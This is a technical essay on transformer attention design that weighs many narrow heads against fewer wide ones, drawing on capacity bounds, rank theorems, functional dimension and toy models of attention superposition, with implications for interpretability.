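$$\text{noise} \approx \frac{B}{d_{model}}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

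A true match scores $d_k$, so the noise must stay below some fixed fraction of $d_k$. Rearranging gives the width that a head needs:

$$d_k \;\ge\; c\,\frac{B^2}{d_{model}^2}\,\log m$$

The width a head needs grows with the square of the number of items it serves. A head that serves twice as many items needs four times the width, while two heads of the original size need only twice the width in total. A single head that serves every item has $B = m$ and needs a width of order $(m/d_{model})^2 \log m$. If $m/d_{model}$ heads serve $d_{model}$ items each, every head needs a width of order $\log m$, and together they need $(m/d_{model})\log m$. This total matches the minimum from the counting argument up to a constant factor, so no other design could do much better.

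| 512 items, residual width 64 | One head | Eight heads |
|---|---|---|
| Relations per head | 512 | 64 |
| Squared strength of leakage, relative to the signature | 8 | 1 |
| Width per head, with logarithms in base 2 | 64 × 9 = 576 | 9 |
| Total key dimension | 576 | 72 |

The last two rows leave out the constants, so they illustrate how the need grows and aren't predictions for a real layer.

Splitting further would not help, because even without leakage a head needs a width of order $\log m$ to tell signatures apart. 16 heads would therefore need about 144 dimensions in total instead of 72. The best number of heads is thus close to $m/d_{model}$, the number of items per residual dimension, which Adler calls the compression.

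Adler says that the single-head figure applies only within this method of signatures and leakage, and that another single-head design might do better. The worked case confirms that 576 cannot be a general minimum. At a residual width of 64, $W_{QK}$ is a 64-by-64 matrix, so any head with 576-dimensional keys has an equivalent with 64-dimensional keys that gives exactly the same scores. If one head can store these relations at all, 64 dimensions are enough. More generally, key dimensions beyond the residual width do not let a single head produce any new scores.

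The method also depends on how the embeddings overlap. For sparse vectors of zeros and ones, Adler's construction needs smaller groups of items and more heads, and its total budget rises by another factor of $\log m$.

### The extra width that softmax requires

A real attention head has to give the right item most of the attention, not just the highest score. Adler therefore analyses a second version in which each head applies its own softmax, the layer adds up the attention weights from all heads, and a relation counts as present if the sum exceeds ½.

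In the construction, the right item scores at least $¾\,d_k$ and every other item at most $¼\,d_k$. After the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the gap is $½\sqrt{d_k}$. In a context of $\ell$ items, the head then gives the right one at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\ell - 1)\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

of its attention. A few values show how strongly this guarantee depends on width and context length:

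| Key width | Context of 16 items | Context of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33% | under 1% |
| 64 | 78% | 5% |
| 256 | 99.5% | 75% |

To keep the share high as contexts grow, the key width has to rise with $(\log \ell)^2$. The softmax imposes this minimum width on each head, however few relations it holds, which makes many narrow heads less attractive. The budget for the multi-head design rises to order $(m/d_{model})(\log m)^2$, and its advantage over one head shrinks to a factor of order $(m/d_{model})/\log m$. For 512 items at width 64, that factor is about 1, so the formula alone shows no advantage. The gain becomes clear only with much stronger compression or favourable constants.

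Adler calls the floor unavoidable in the derivation, but says in the paper's limitations that it is unclear whether the extra logarithm is needed. The floor assumes that the entries of queries and keys have a fixed size. Training can make them larger, and doubling every entry of $W_Q$ doubles the gap without adding a dimension.

Larger entries have a drawback, though. In any context, most heads have no relation to detect for a given item. The construction relies on these heads spreading their attention evenly, which adds about $(h-1)/\ell$ to the total for every item. With 8 heads and 16 items, that is 7/16, close to the threshold of ½, so the guarantee requires contexts that are long compared with the number of heads. If training sharpens all the scores, a head with no relation to detect may instead attend strongly to a wrong item.

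### What trained layers needed

The hand-built layers prove that certain budgets are sufficient, but training might fail to find such solutions or might find better ones. Adler trained query and key matrices on frozen random embeddings, with 64 to 512 items, residual widths of 16 to 64, and between 1 and 64 heads. Each context had 16 items. Adler scored each layer by F1, which falls both when the layer misses relations and when it outputs false ones. The threshold for each setting was the smallest $D_K$ at which some number of heads gave an average F1 of at least 0.99 over ten runs.

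Performance changed abruptly. Below a certain $D_K$ the layers failed, and slightly above it they were almost perfect. A single head often failed to reach 0.99 at any budget tested, including in the case of 512 items at width 64. The thresholds lay close to a straight line:

$$D_K^\star \approx 1.19\,\frac{m\log m}{d_{model}} \qquad (R^2 = 0.944)$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The three settings with a residual width of 16 and more than 64 items needed more than the line predicts, which fits the theory's assumption that $d_{model}$ is well above $\log m$. Without these three settings, the slope is 0.966 and $R^2$ is 0.992.

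Adler doesn't state the base of this logarithm, but it is almost certainly 2. A similar fit for denser sets of relations uses base 2, and the reported head widths also support base 2. At residual width 32, the best heads were 16 wide for 256 items and 9 wide for 512 items. All the head counts were powers of two, so the total width across heads must have been a number such as 32, 64 or 128 for 256 items and 72, 144 or 288 for 512 items. In base 2, the line with slope 0.966 gives totals of 62 and 139, close to 64 and 144. With natural logarithms it gives 43 and 96, which are not close to any possible total.

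For 512 items, the main fit then gives these budgets:

| Residual width | $m\log_2 m / d_{model}$ | Fitted $D_K^\star$ | Width of the best heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 288 | 343 | 7 |
| 32 | 144 | 171 | 9 |
| 64 | 72 | 86 | 14 |

At a residual width of 64, the line with slope 0.966 gives 70 instead of 86. Four heads of width 14 would have a total width of 56, and eight would have 112, so individual settings can differ noticeably from either line.

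The best number of heads also rose with compression, roughly as $1.65\,m/d_{model} - 6.64$, though this fit is looser ($R^2 = 0.824$). This formula gives about 7 heads for 512 items at width 64 and 46 at width 16. Heads at the threshold were between 5 and 24 dimensions wide. Adler gives 11 as the median, but the twelve widths in the paper have a median of 8, and 11 is their mean. These heads are far narrower than the 64- or 128-dimensional heads common in language models.

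Another series of runs kept eight items per residual dimension, going from 128 items at width 16 to 4,096 at width 512. With this ratio fixed, the formula depends only on $\log m$, so 32 times as many items should need less than twice the key budget. From 512 items upwards, the measured budget grew about as slowly as the formula predicts.

To separate the effect of relations from that of items, Adler kept 128 items at width 32 and varied the number of partners per item. The required budget rose in proportion to the total number of relations, and the best number of heads did too, roughly. With two partners per item, a single head stayed well below perfect accuracy, and with four partners, two heads did too. The constant in this fit was 0.46, less than half that of the main fit, so the experiments are better evidence for how the budget grows than for the exact budget needed per relation.

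### Adding softmax, values and real embeddings

Adler then added a softmax to each head, which the simple model had left out. Several heads still beat one in every example where the items clearly outnumbered the residual dimensions, and all the thresholds moved to larger budgets, as the theory predicts. The only example without a clear advantage for several heads had 64 items at width 32.

In a version with values, the model had to retrieve the partner's vector instead of just marking the relation. With 64 items at width 16, a single head's error stayed high however large the budget, while four or more heads reduced it sharply. At width 32, with less compression, a single head was competitive and at low budgets sometimes beat 16 very narrow ones, but four or eight heads still reached the lowest error. This version mixed the values using raw scores instead of a softmax, so it tests values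 separately from the softmax floor.

The most realistic test used a complete transformer block with an attention layer, a small MLP layer and GPT-2's token embeddings, which stayed frozen. The items were 6,144 common tokens and the residual width was 768, so there were again eight items per dimension. If the weights store a relation from "river" to "green", for example, and one of the 16 pairs in the context is "green" with "seven", the model must answer "seven" when given "river". Adler added the two embeddings of each pair in a single position, so the model never had to attend to two places.

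The block had 1, 2, 4 or 8 heads and a $D_K$ of 64, 128, 256 or 512, with seven runs for each combination. Four or eight heads usually did best, and with enough heads accuracy came close to perfect as $D_K$ approached 512. Single heads improved between 64 and 128 dimensions, but at 256 and 512 some runs collapsed to an accuracy near zero and the others stalled at about 0.81. When $D_K$ was 64, eight heads did worse than fewer, wider heads because 8 dimensions per head was too narrow.

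The single heads here were narrower than the residual stream, so the 0.81 plateau isn't due to key vectors that are longer than $W_{QK}$ can use. It may not be purely a storage limit either, because the collapsed runs found no useful solution, while some other runs with the same number of weights found a fairly good one. Adler therefore credits multiple heads with more stable training as well as better storage. The experiment shows that splitting the budget helped, but it doesn't separate those two benefits.

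The line fitted to the simple layers also doesn't carry over directly to the full block. For 6,144 items at width 768, it predicts a budget of 120, but accuracy there levelled off only near 512. Softmax and the harder task could both account for the difference.

### How far this reaches in language models

Some evidence from larger models agrees with the theory. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats attention as a memory of key–value pairs. It finds that linear attention, which has no softmax, recalls reliably only if the number of pairs is at most on the order of the key width, because noise accumulates quickly beyond that. The same researchers trained versions of GPT-2 at a fixed total width. According to Adler, using fewer heads made ordinary softmax attention worse but improved a linear version, which fits the idea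 that extra heads help only if something stops their noise from adding up.

For long contexts, however, fewer and wider heads work better. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compared heads of 128, 256 and 512 dimensions in the layers that attend to the whole text, keeping the total width fixed. The models had 0.6 or 3 billion parameters and were tested on retrieval from texts of 4,000 to 262,000 tokens. From the narrowest heads to the widest, the average score rose from 31 to 41 in the smaller models and from 36 to 51 in the larger ones. Results varied a lot between runs of the smaller models, and each larger model had only one run. Loss in ordinary pretraining hardly changed with head width.

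Retrieval depended more on the width of queries and keys than on that of values, as expected if the softmax floor were responsible. The formula for the hand-built layer guarantees the right token in a context of 262,144 tokens only 0.1 percent of the attention with 128-dimensional keys, but 24 percent with 512-dimensional ones. However, Tokui and colleagues found that the sharpness of attention didn't fully explain the difference. Wider heads gained more from extra training on long texts even when the attention matrices were frozen, so much of the benefit came from how the rest of the network adapted. These results don't refute the storage theory, which concerns heads far narrower than 128 dimensions and relations stored in the weights, but they show that the best split for storing relations needn't be the best for finding something in a long text.

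The theory also leaves out position. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key dimensions at different frequencies, and a narrower head has fewer pairs. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), splitting a fixed width across four heads instead of using one head lowered the peak attention at a length of 48 tokens from 0.69 to 0.30.

### Less interference, but still many relations per head

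The theory is encouraging for interpretability in one respect: if a layer has to store a fixed set of relations, dividing them among more heads leaves fewer in each. In the worked case, a single head would hold all 512 relations, but eight heads would hold 64 each.

But 64 relations are still a lot for one head, and the construction doesn't require them to be related to each other. Adler divides the items into arbitrary groups, because the noise depends only on how many items a head handles. One head might link Paris to France, a bracket to its partner and a surname to a first name. Such a head would be very polysemantic, even though it stores its relations almost without error. In the trained layers, 14-dimensional heads at the threshold for 512 items must also have held many relations, an average of 64 each when there were eight heads and 128 when there were four.

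The number of relations per head also grows with the model's width. At the best split, each head holds about $d_{model}$ relations, so the theory predicts about 768 per head in a layer as wide as GPT-2 small's and over 12,000 per head in one as wide as GPT-3's. Adding heads in proportion to compression limits the noise, but each head still holds many relations.

A head that recognises many relations can still be easy to describe if they are all of one kind, such as 200 capitals linked to their countries. Whether training produces such heads depends on whether it groups related items together. Adler's experiments can't show whether it does, because they pair items at random, leaving no natural groups to find. They also measure how well the whole layer recovers relations, rather than which relations each head recognises. Text has far more structure than random pairs, so heads in a language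 model might each handle related items, but the theory gives no reason to expect this.

There is also reason to expect some jobs to spread over several heads. Adler suggests that copying an important relation into more than one head can reduce noise, which might explain why people can remove many heads from trained models with little loss. Such copies would make a model more reliable but harder to audit, because removing one head would not reveal everything that the relation does. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes that many heads often seem to do the same thing on a particular kind of text. Using more heads can reduce errors from sharing dimensions, but the heads may still share work as much as before, or more.

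*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* describes a small model that had to attend either one or three tokens back, depending on a marker in the text. One head learned to do both perfectly. A model with two heads was equally accurate. It could have used a separate head for each distance, but it spread the three-back selection across both heads, so neither head's average attention pattern accounted for it.

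## The view that heads must be wide enough for their work

Adler's theory favours narrow heads because recognising a stored relation takes few dimensions. Researchers who want wider heads reply that some attention operations can't be split across narrow ones. If a layer had to compare two tokens on hundreds of properties at once, each narrow head would compare only some of them, and the layer couldn't add up the partial scores because each head applies its own softmax. On this view, designers should first make each head wide enough for its work and then decide how many heads of that width the model has room for.

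### Producing every attention pattern

The best-known argument of this kind is a theorem by Bhojanapalli and colleagues about the attention patterns that one head can produce. It concerns a text of $n$ tokens and a table of positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ in which each row adds up to one. If the head dimension and the residual width are both at least $n$, and the token vectors are linearly independent, the head can produce any such table exactly with a suitable choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If the head dimension is below $n$, no choice works for some texts and tables.

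The proof of the positive half builds the weights directly:

1. Because the token vectors are independent, some matrix turns the vector of token $i$ into a list of $n$ numbers with a 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Use this list as the query.
2. Let the key of token $j$ be the list $\sqrt{d_{head}}\,(\log A_{1j}, \dots, \log A_{nj})$. The score of tokens $i$ and $j$ is then $\log A_{ij}$.
3. The softmax takes exponentials, which turns the logarithms back into $A_{ij}$.

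The proof of the negative half uses an example with two tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the weights are, so it always splits its attention evenly and cannot produce a 75 to 25 split.

This example has a residual width of 1, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the head dimension. With a residual width of 2 and independent token vectors, a one-dimensional head can produce any attention pattern over two tokens. In general, $n-1$ dimensions are enough for $n$ tokens, because adding the same constant to all of one token's scores doesn't change the softmax, so one column of the score table can be chosen freely.

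*Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) shows that the head dimension caps the rank of the score table, however elaborately the queries and keys are computed. Earlier layers can't remove this cap, but they can sometimes make the comparison between queries and keys unnecessary by moving information between tokens beforehand. In models where tokens can't attend to later tokens, about half of the table is irrelevant, but the required head dimension still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

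### BERT with more and narrower heads

Bhojanapalli and colleagues connected the theorem to results from BERT-large, which was pretrained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. With eight heads, each head has 128 dimensions, and with more than eight, each head has fewer dimensions than the sequence has tokens. Scores on SQuAD, which tests question answering, and MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell as the number of heads rose above eight.

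| Heads | Head dimension | SQuAD F1 | SQuAD exact match | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 84.10 | 85.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 83.75 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 83.48 | 84.4 |

The drop in F1 is consistent with the theorem, but it is small. With heads a quarter as wide as supposedly necessary, F1 fell by less than half a point, while repeated runs of one model differed by around 0.1 points.

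Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose setting the head dimension to the sequence length, regardless of the number of heads. They also prove that the resulting layer can compute every function that a standard layer with the same number of narrower heads can, and some that the standard layer can't. Each added head then adds weights, but they argue that the change saves parameters overall because a model can have many heads of a useful size without a wider residual stream. A model with a residual width of 512 and 32 heads of 128 dimensions reached an F1 of 90.95 with 319 million parameters, about the same as the best BERT-large, which has a residual width of 1,024.

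Their other results make it hard to credit head dimension specifically. All the models in this table have a residual width of 512:

| Heads × dimension | Parameters | SQuAD F1 | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 32 | 130 million | 88.53 | 82.5 |
| 8 × 64 | 142 million | 89.51 | 83.4 |
| 8 × 128 | 168 million | 89.60 | 83.5 |
| 8 × 256 | 218 million | 90.33 | 83.9 |
| 16 × 128 | 218 million | 90.43 | 83.9 |
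| 32 × 128 | 319 million | 90.95 | 84.9 |

F1 rises with the number of parameters throughout. The two models with 218 million parameters perform almost identically, although one has heads twice as wide. There is also no sign of a threshold at 128 dimensions, since going from 64 to 128 gained 0.09 points of F1 and going from 128 to 256 gained 0.73. In a separate language-modelling experiment on sequences of up to 256 tokens, models with "fixed" heads of only 32 dimensions, far fewer than the theorem requires, still beat standard models with twice the residual width. The experiments are good evidence for giving attention more total width, but weak evidence that a head needs as many dimensions as the text has tokens.

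### Contexts far longer than the head dimension

Heads in current models are much narrower than the theorem requires. A common arrangement is a head of 128 dimensions reading 8,192 tokens, which gives it 1/64 of the dimensions it would need to produce every pattern.

Such heads work because language doesn't require every attention pattern. A useful head usually attends to a few relevant tokens, such as the last mention of a name. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) cites a result by Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2023) that, for a text of $n$ tokens, a head dimension of order $\log n$ is enough for any sparse pattern, in which each token attends to only a few others. The short random signatures in Adler's construction make this plausible. Going from 8,192 tokens to 262,144 multiplies the length by 32 but raises its logarithm by less than half.

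Amsel and colleagues also point out that the theorem concerns a single head and implies nothing about what many narrow heads can do together. They asked whether a layer can make up for narrow heads by having more of them, and found a task for which it mostly can't.

### Finding the nearest point

In the nearest-neighbour task, the layer receives $N$ points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a query point $y$, all vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions. It must output the point closest to $y$:

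$$f(x_1,\dots,x_N;\,y) = \underset{x \in \{x_1,\dots,x_N\}}{\arg\min}\ \lVert x - y \rVert$$

This is a simple version of semantic search, where a system looks for the stored entry most similar to a request.

One head of full dimension can find the point closest to $y$ among any number of points and copy it. For unit vectors, $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot y$, so the closest point is the one with the largest dot product with $y$. If $W_{QK}$ is the identity matrix times a large constant, the attention scores are these dot products scaled up, and the softmax puts nearly all the attention on the closest point. If $W_{OV}$ is the identity, the head copies that point unchanged.

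A narrower head has to judge closeness from part of the vectors. Suppose there are two random points and the head sees only $r$ of their $d$ entries. For large $d$ it picks the right one with a probability of about

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{r/d}$$

With 64 dimensions, a head with access to 16 of them is right about 67 percent of the time, and one with access to 32 is right about 75 percent of the time. Even a head that lacks only one dimension is wrong about 4 percent of the time, because the two points are often almost equally far away and any single entry can determine which is closer.

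Adding heads helps surprisingly little. Amsel and colleagues prove that the average squared error stays above $\epsilon$ unless the number of heads is at least roughly

$$H \gtrsim (d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$$

leaving out constants. For a fixed dimension and very small errors, the required number grows exponentially with $d - r$. The bound already holds for two points at right angles. It also holds for any rule that computes attention from an $r$-dimensional view of the points, so changing how the head encodes position doesn't get around it.

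The proof works by splitting the target into components of increasing degree, much as one splits a sound into frequencies. All directions matter equally in this task, so the target is spread evenly over the components of each degree, but a narrow head can reach only those that involve its own $r$ directions. The notes to a talk by Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, cover a simplified case in which heads copy points unchanged. Their counting gives these numbers for heads of 16 dimensions in a space of 64:

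| Degree | Components in the target | Most that one head can reach | Heads needed to reach them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 45,696 | 969 | 48 |
| 5 | 10,378,368 | 20,349 | 511 |

The usual split of 64 dimensions into four heads of 16 thus has enough heads for the first degree and far too few for the third. (Even degrees play no part in this target.)

Amsel and colleagues also built a harder target by combining many nearest-neighbour problems with different biases. About $2d^2$ full-dimension heads can approximate it to any accuracy. Narrower heads can't get below a constant error unless their number or their output weights are exponentially large in $d - r$.

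### What happened in trained models

To test the theory, Amsel and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, including MLP layers, on 16 random points in 64 dimensions. The models had to match each point with the one farthest from it, since its nearest neighbour would have been itself. One-layer models learned the task accurately only with heads of 64 dimensions. Models with 128 heads of 32 dimensions failed, even though they have 64 times as many attention weights as a single 64-dimensional head. An earlier version of the work, *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024), describes this configuration.

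More layers helped narrow heads, but not enough. The best narrow-headed model had five layers, each with 64 times the usual number of attention weights, and did no better than a single layer with one full-dimension head. (This comparison leaves out the five-layer models of standard size, which had trouble training.)

A more familiar task gave a similar result. In an experiment by Garg and colleagues (2022), a transformer with eight heads per layer saw example inputs and outputs of a linear function and had to predict the output for a new input. Amsel and colleagues reran the experiment with head dimensions from 48 down to 3, keeping the number of parameters fixed, and found that models with fewer, wider heads were significantly more accurate.

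The farthest-point models also offer some evidence about readability. In the 2024 version, Amsel and colleagues examined one-layer models with full-dimension heads and found that $W_{QK}$ had become almost exactly the identity matrix times a large negative number. This is easy to interpret for anyone who knows the task, because it means the head attends to the point least like the current one. Models with several layers and several full-dimension heads seemed to learn a different and less interpretable strategy, so the clean solution depended on more than width. Still, it is an example of one very wide head doing exactly one job, which narrower heads could only approximate together.

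### How a second layer can help

Narrow heads can do much better at the nearest-neighbour task if a later layer combines their outputs by majority vote. With two points, a random one-dimensional head in 64 dimensions picks the right one about 53 percent of the time. If 1,001 such heads were right independently at that rate, the majority would be right about 97 percent of the time.

An attention layer on its own can't take a majority vote because it adds its heads' outputs, which produces a blend of the two points with a slightly larger share of the winner. Amsel and colleagues therefore add two dimensions to each vector to hold a label. The first layer's output then shows which label received more votes, and a second layer looks up the point with that label. This construction uses on the order of $d^3/\epsilon^2$ one-dimensional heads, far fewer than a single layer needs when the permitted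 error is small.

The construction works only for two points. Counting votes among $N$ candidates seems to require a network that grows with $N$, whereas the single wide head works for any $N$. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no fixed transformer of any depth can approximate the task for every $N$ if its heads are narrower than $d$. Consistent with this, their two-layer models with narrow heads became less accurate as the number of points grew, while models with full-dimension heads did not. But the conjecture is unproven, and whether it holds for deep networks matters a great deal because language models have dozens of layers. The extra label dimensions also greatly helped three-layer models, so some of the narrow heads' difficulty may come from a lack of working space in the residual stream.

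### More dimensions than the input has

Chlon and Chlon show that a head can need more dimensions than the data it compares, although the nearest-neighbour task may suggest otherwise. Their tokens are directions in three-dimensional space, and the head must learn a fairly detailed function of the angle between two directions. Separate networks compute the queries and keys, which can therefore contain any useful property of a direction. A head must represent the target function as a sum of products, which takes 36 terms. A head of 4 dimensions can capture at most 37 percent of the signal, and a head of 16 at most 79 percent.

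The narrower heads also develop misleading preferences for certain directions. The target treats all directions alike, but its terms come in groups of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 that preserve this symmetry only when the head has the whole group. A head of 6 dimensions can fit the first two groups and only part of the third, so rotating both tokens together changes the response of the best such head. Every rotated copy of this head is equally good, and which one training produces is arbitrary. A researcher might conclude that the directions it favors have a special meaning, when the preference arises only because the head has too few dimensions. Heads that Chlon and Chlon trained with squared error lost and regained the symmetry at exactly the predicted dimensions. With a sharply focused softmax, the results matched the prediction less closely, and asymmetric heads often did better than the best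 symmetric ones even where whole groups fitted.

### How many of the weights count

The arguments so far favour wide heads, but there is also a mathematical argument against them. Different sets of weights can give a head exactly the same behaviour. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix $M$ and all keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. $M$ has $d_{head}^2$ entries, so $d_{head}^2$ of the head's query and key weights are redundant. The same applies to values and outputs. A layer's functional dimension is the number of independent ways changing its weights can change what it computes. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) studies this number for attention without a softmax.

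*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, proves that for almost all weights in a standard layer there are no other redundancies, apart from swapping whole heads, which doesn't affect the count. Subtracting the redundant weights from the total gives

$$4\,h\,d_{head}\,d_{model} - 2\,h\,d_{head}^2 \;=\; 4\,d_{model}^2 - \frac{2\,d_{model}^2}{h}$$

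where the right-hand side assumes the usual $h \cdot d_{head} = d_{model}$. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, puts the same point as a share: with one head, half the weights are redundant, and with $h$ heads only $1/(2h)$ are. For a layer as wide as that of GPT-2 small, the numbers are:

| Heads × dimension | Weights | Functional dimension | Share of weights that count |
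|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 768 | 2,359,296 | 1,179,648 | 50% |
| 3 × 256 | 2,359,296 | 1,966,080 | 83% |
| 12 × 64 | 2,359,296 | 2,260,992 | 96% |
| 48 × 16 | 2,359,296 | 2,334,720 | 99% |

Splitting a fixed budget into more heads therefore lets the layer vary in more ways, which seems to affect how much a model can memorise. When the ICML researchers changed the number of heads at a fixed parameter count, the number of bits a model could memorise per parameter also changed. Most of that variation disappeared when they divided by functional dimension instead of by parameter count. An experiment that compares one head with several at equal parameter counts is thus comparing layers with different capacities.

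However, nearly all of the gain comes from the first few splits. Going from 12 heads to 48 adds only 3 percent, so functional dimension is a weak reason to make heads narrower than they already are. The gain is even smaller in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, because Morrow finds that the rotation removes most of the query-key redundancy. Functional dimension also counts all variation equally, whether or not it is useful. Forty-eight heads of 16 dimensions have more freedom than one of 768, but they still cannot carry out the exact nearest-neighbour search that the single head can.

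### More attention patterns from the same heads

In a standard layer of fixed width, adding heads to get more attention patterns makes each head narrower. But with too few heads, the number of parameters a model needs can grow exponentially with sequence length, as Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*. In *Interleaved Head Attention*, Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) weaken the trade-off between the number of attention patterns and head width by letting heads share their queries and keys.

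Each head receives $P$ new queries, each a learned mixture of all the heads' queries, along with $P$ new keys and $P$ new values made the same way. All of them keep the original head dimension. Any new query can pair with any new key, so one head can form up to $P^2$ patterns instead of one. In a simplified model without a softmax, a standard layer needs 16 heads to follow chains of related facts of 16 different lengths, one head per length. The interleaved version needs 4, because four queries and four keys can combine in 16 ways. The mixing adds $4h^2P$ weights, or 32,000 in a layer with 20 heads and $P = 20$, compared with about 26 million for the rest of the attention layer at a residual width of 2,560.

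The method takes more compute than its parameter count suggests, because each token becomes $P$ virtual tokens, which multiplies the compute for full attention by $P^2$. To keep total compute about equal to a standard model's, Duvvuri and colleagues restrict attention in four out of five layers to a short window of recent text.

The models had 2.4 billion parameters and 20 heads of 128 dimensions. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples, the interleaved model solved 34.3 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 29.5 percent for a standard model. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, the interleaved model averaged 44.0 percent and the standard model 35.0 percent. Part of that difference may be due to the interleaved model's short attention windows, because a model with standard heads and a similar mixture of short and full attention scored 40.6 percent. Results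 on programming were mixed.

These gains show that width wasn't the only limit on 128-dimensional heads, since the model improved with more attention patterns at the same head dimension. But each pattern is still computed from scores that sum 128 terms, so the method doesn't remove the rank limit. It may also make heads harder to interpret, because a standard head has one attention pattern, while one of these could have hundreds, built from queries and keys that originate in other heads.

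### Which tasks need wide heads

The case for wide heads is strongest for tasks that require fine comparisons across many properties at once, where no small subset of those properties determines the answer. Nearest-neighbour search is the clearest example. Wider heads also helped the models that Amsel and colleagues trained to predict a linear function from examples. In language, the closest equivalent would be choosing the passage most similar in meaning to the current one when several are nearly as similar. Tokui and colleagues found better long-context retrieval with wider heads. The need for fine comparisons could partly explain this result, though their experiments didn't isolate it.

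Finding an exact match is much easier than searching for the nearest of many similar vectors. To find the earlier occurrence of a particular name, a head only has to distinguish that name from the others, and short signatures are enough for this. Much of what researchers have found heads doing, such as joining the pieces of a word or finding an opening quote, looks more like exact matching than like this kind of search.

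For some other tasks, only the heads' total width matters. Amsel and colleagues cite a result by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) on finding three tokens that together satisfy a condition. One attention layer can do this only if the product of the head count, the head dimension and the number of bits of precision exceeds roughly the number of tokens. At the same precision, sixteen heads of 16 dimensions meet this requirement whenever two heads of 128 do. In a theory by Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2024), the number of examples attention can memorise likewise depends on the product of head count and dimension.

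It isn't clear how often ordinary text requires the fine comparisons that need wide heads. The lower bounds rely on data with no preferred directions, and Amsel and colleagues acknowledge that text, which consists of discrete tokens, may behave differently. They also note that engineers can often replace trained weight matrices with lower-rank versions without hurting performance, and sometimes improve it. In the talk notes, the speaker declines to argue that low rank is a bad idea in practice for most problems.

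## The view that the head is the wrong unit to read

Many interpretability researchers doubt that jobs and heads roughly line up. The arguments for narrow heads and for wide heads both assume that they do, so that each job could have its own head if heads were the right size. In these researchers' view, an attention layer carries out many attention units, which are elementary operations such as "copy the token that followed this name last time", and these units share the heads. One head may serve several units, or one unit may use several heads, and both are forms of attention superposition.

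Training does little to keep each unit of computation within a single head. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and later layers receive only the sum. If two heads each produce half of a result, the prediction is as good as if one head had produced all of it. Narrower heads give the model more heads, but they don't penalise spreading a unit across several heads. Proponents of this view therefore doubt that resizing heads would make them readable.

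### Skip-trigrams that share heads

The first toy model of attention superposition appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. A skip-trigram has the form A … B → C, meaning that if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, C comes next. "Keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay" are examples.

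All the trigrams in the experiment began with the same token, so a single head would mix them up, as in the earlier "keep" example. Using one head per trigram would avoid this, but when there were more trigrams than heads, the models encoded each trigram across at least two heads.

An example with invented numbers shows how two heads could hold three trigrams. Suppose that after an earlier 0, the tokens 1, 2 and 3 should lead to 6, 7 and 8. When head A attends to 0, it adds −2, 2 and 1 to the scores of 6, 7 and 8. When head B attends to 0, it adds 2, −2 and 1 to the same scores.

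| Current token | Heads that attend to 0 | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | A | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The correct token ranks first in every row. But 8 never ranks first in either head's output alone, so someone who studied the heads one at a time would conclude that the layer predicts 6 and 7. The three researchers therefore urged caution about studying a head in isolation.

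### The correction

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) partly withdrew this interpretation. Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah had worked out what a simpler two-head model was doing, and it turned out that two heads can handle a large number of these trigrams without any error:

1. The first head attends from the current token to itself and predicts the completion as if 0 had appeared earlier. From 1 it predicts 6, from 2 it predicts 7, and so on.
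2. The second head attends to 0 if 0 is present, and then adds nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added.

The prediction stands if 0 is present; otherwise the two heads cancel. Since every trigram begins with the same token, the layer only has to check one condition, however many trigrams there are. Trained models were messier, with each head taking a subset of the trigrams. Even so, the researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best name for what they had found.

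One critic argued more generally that when a computation doesn't line up with the heads, researchers may have misunderstood the algorithm, so the mismatch doesn't prove that there are more units than heads. In this case, the researchers had assumed that a one-layer attention model is a list of skip-trigrams. The layer had more skip-trigrams than heads, but the actual algorithm had two parts and the layer had two heads.

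The same critic found a similar problem in a follow-up toy model. The text contains two signal tokens, each a 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the model has to name which of the ten possible pairs, counting doubles, it contains. A trained model with two heads solved the task by elimination. One head attended to a 2 if there was one, and otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The other head used the reverse order. With a 3 and a 4 in the text, the first head attends to the 3, which rules out any pair with a 2. The second attends to the 4, which rules out any pair with a 1. Each head raises the scores of the pairs that remain possible, and 3–4 is the only pair whose score both heads raise.

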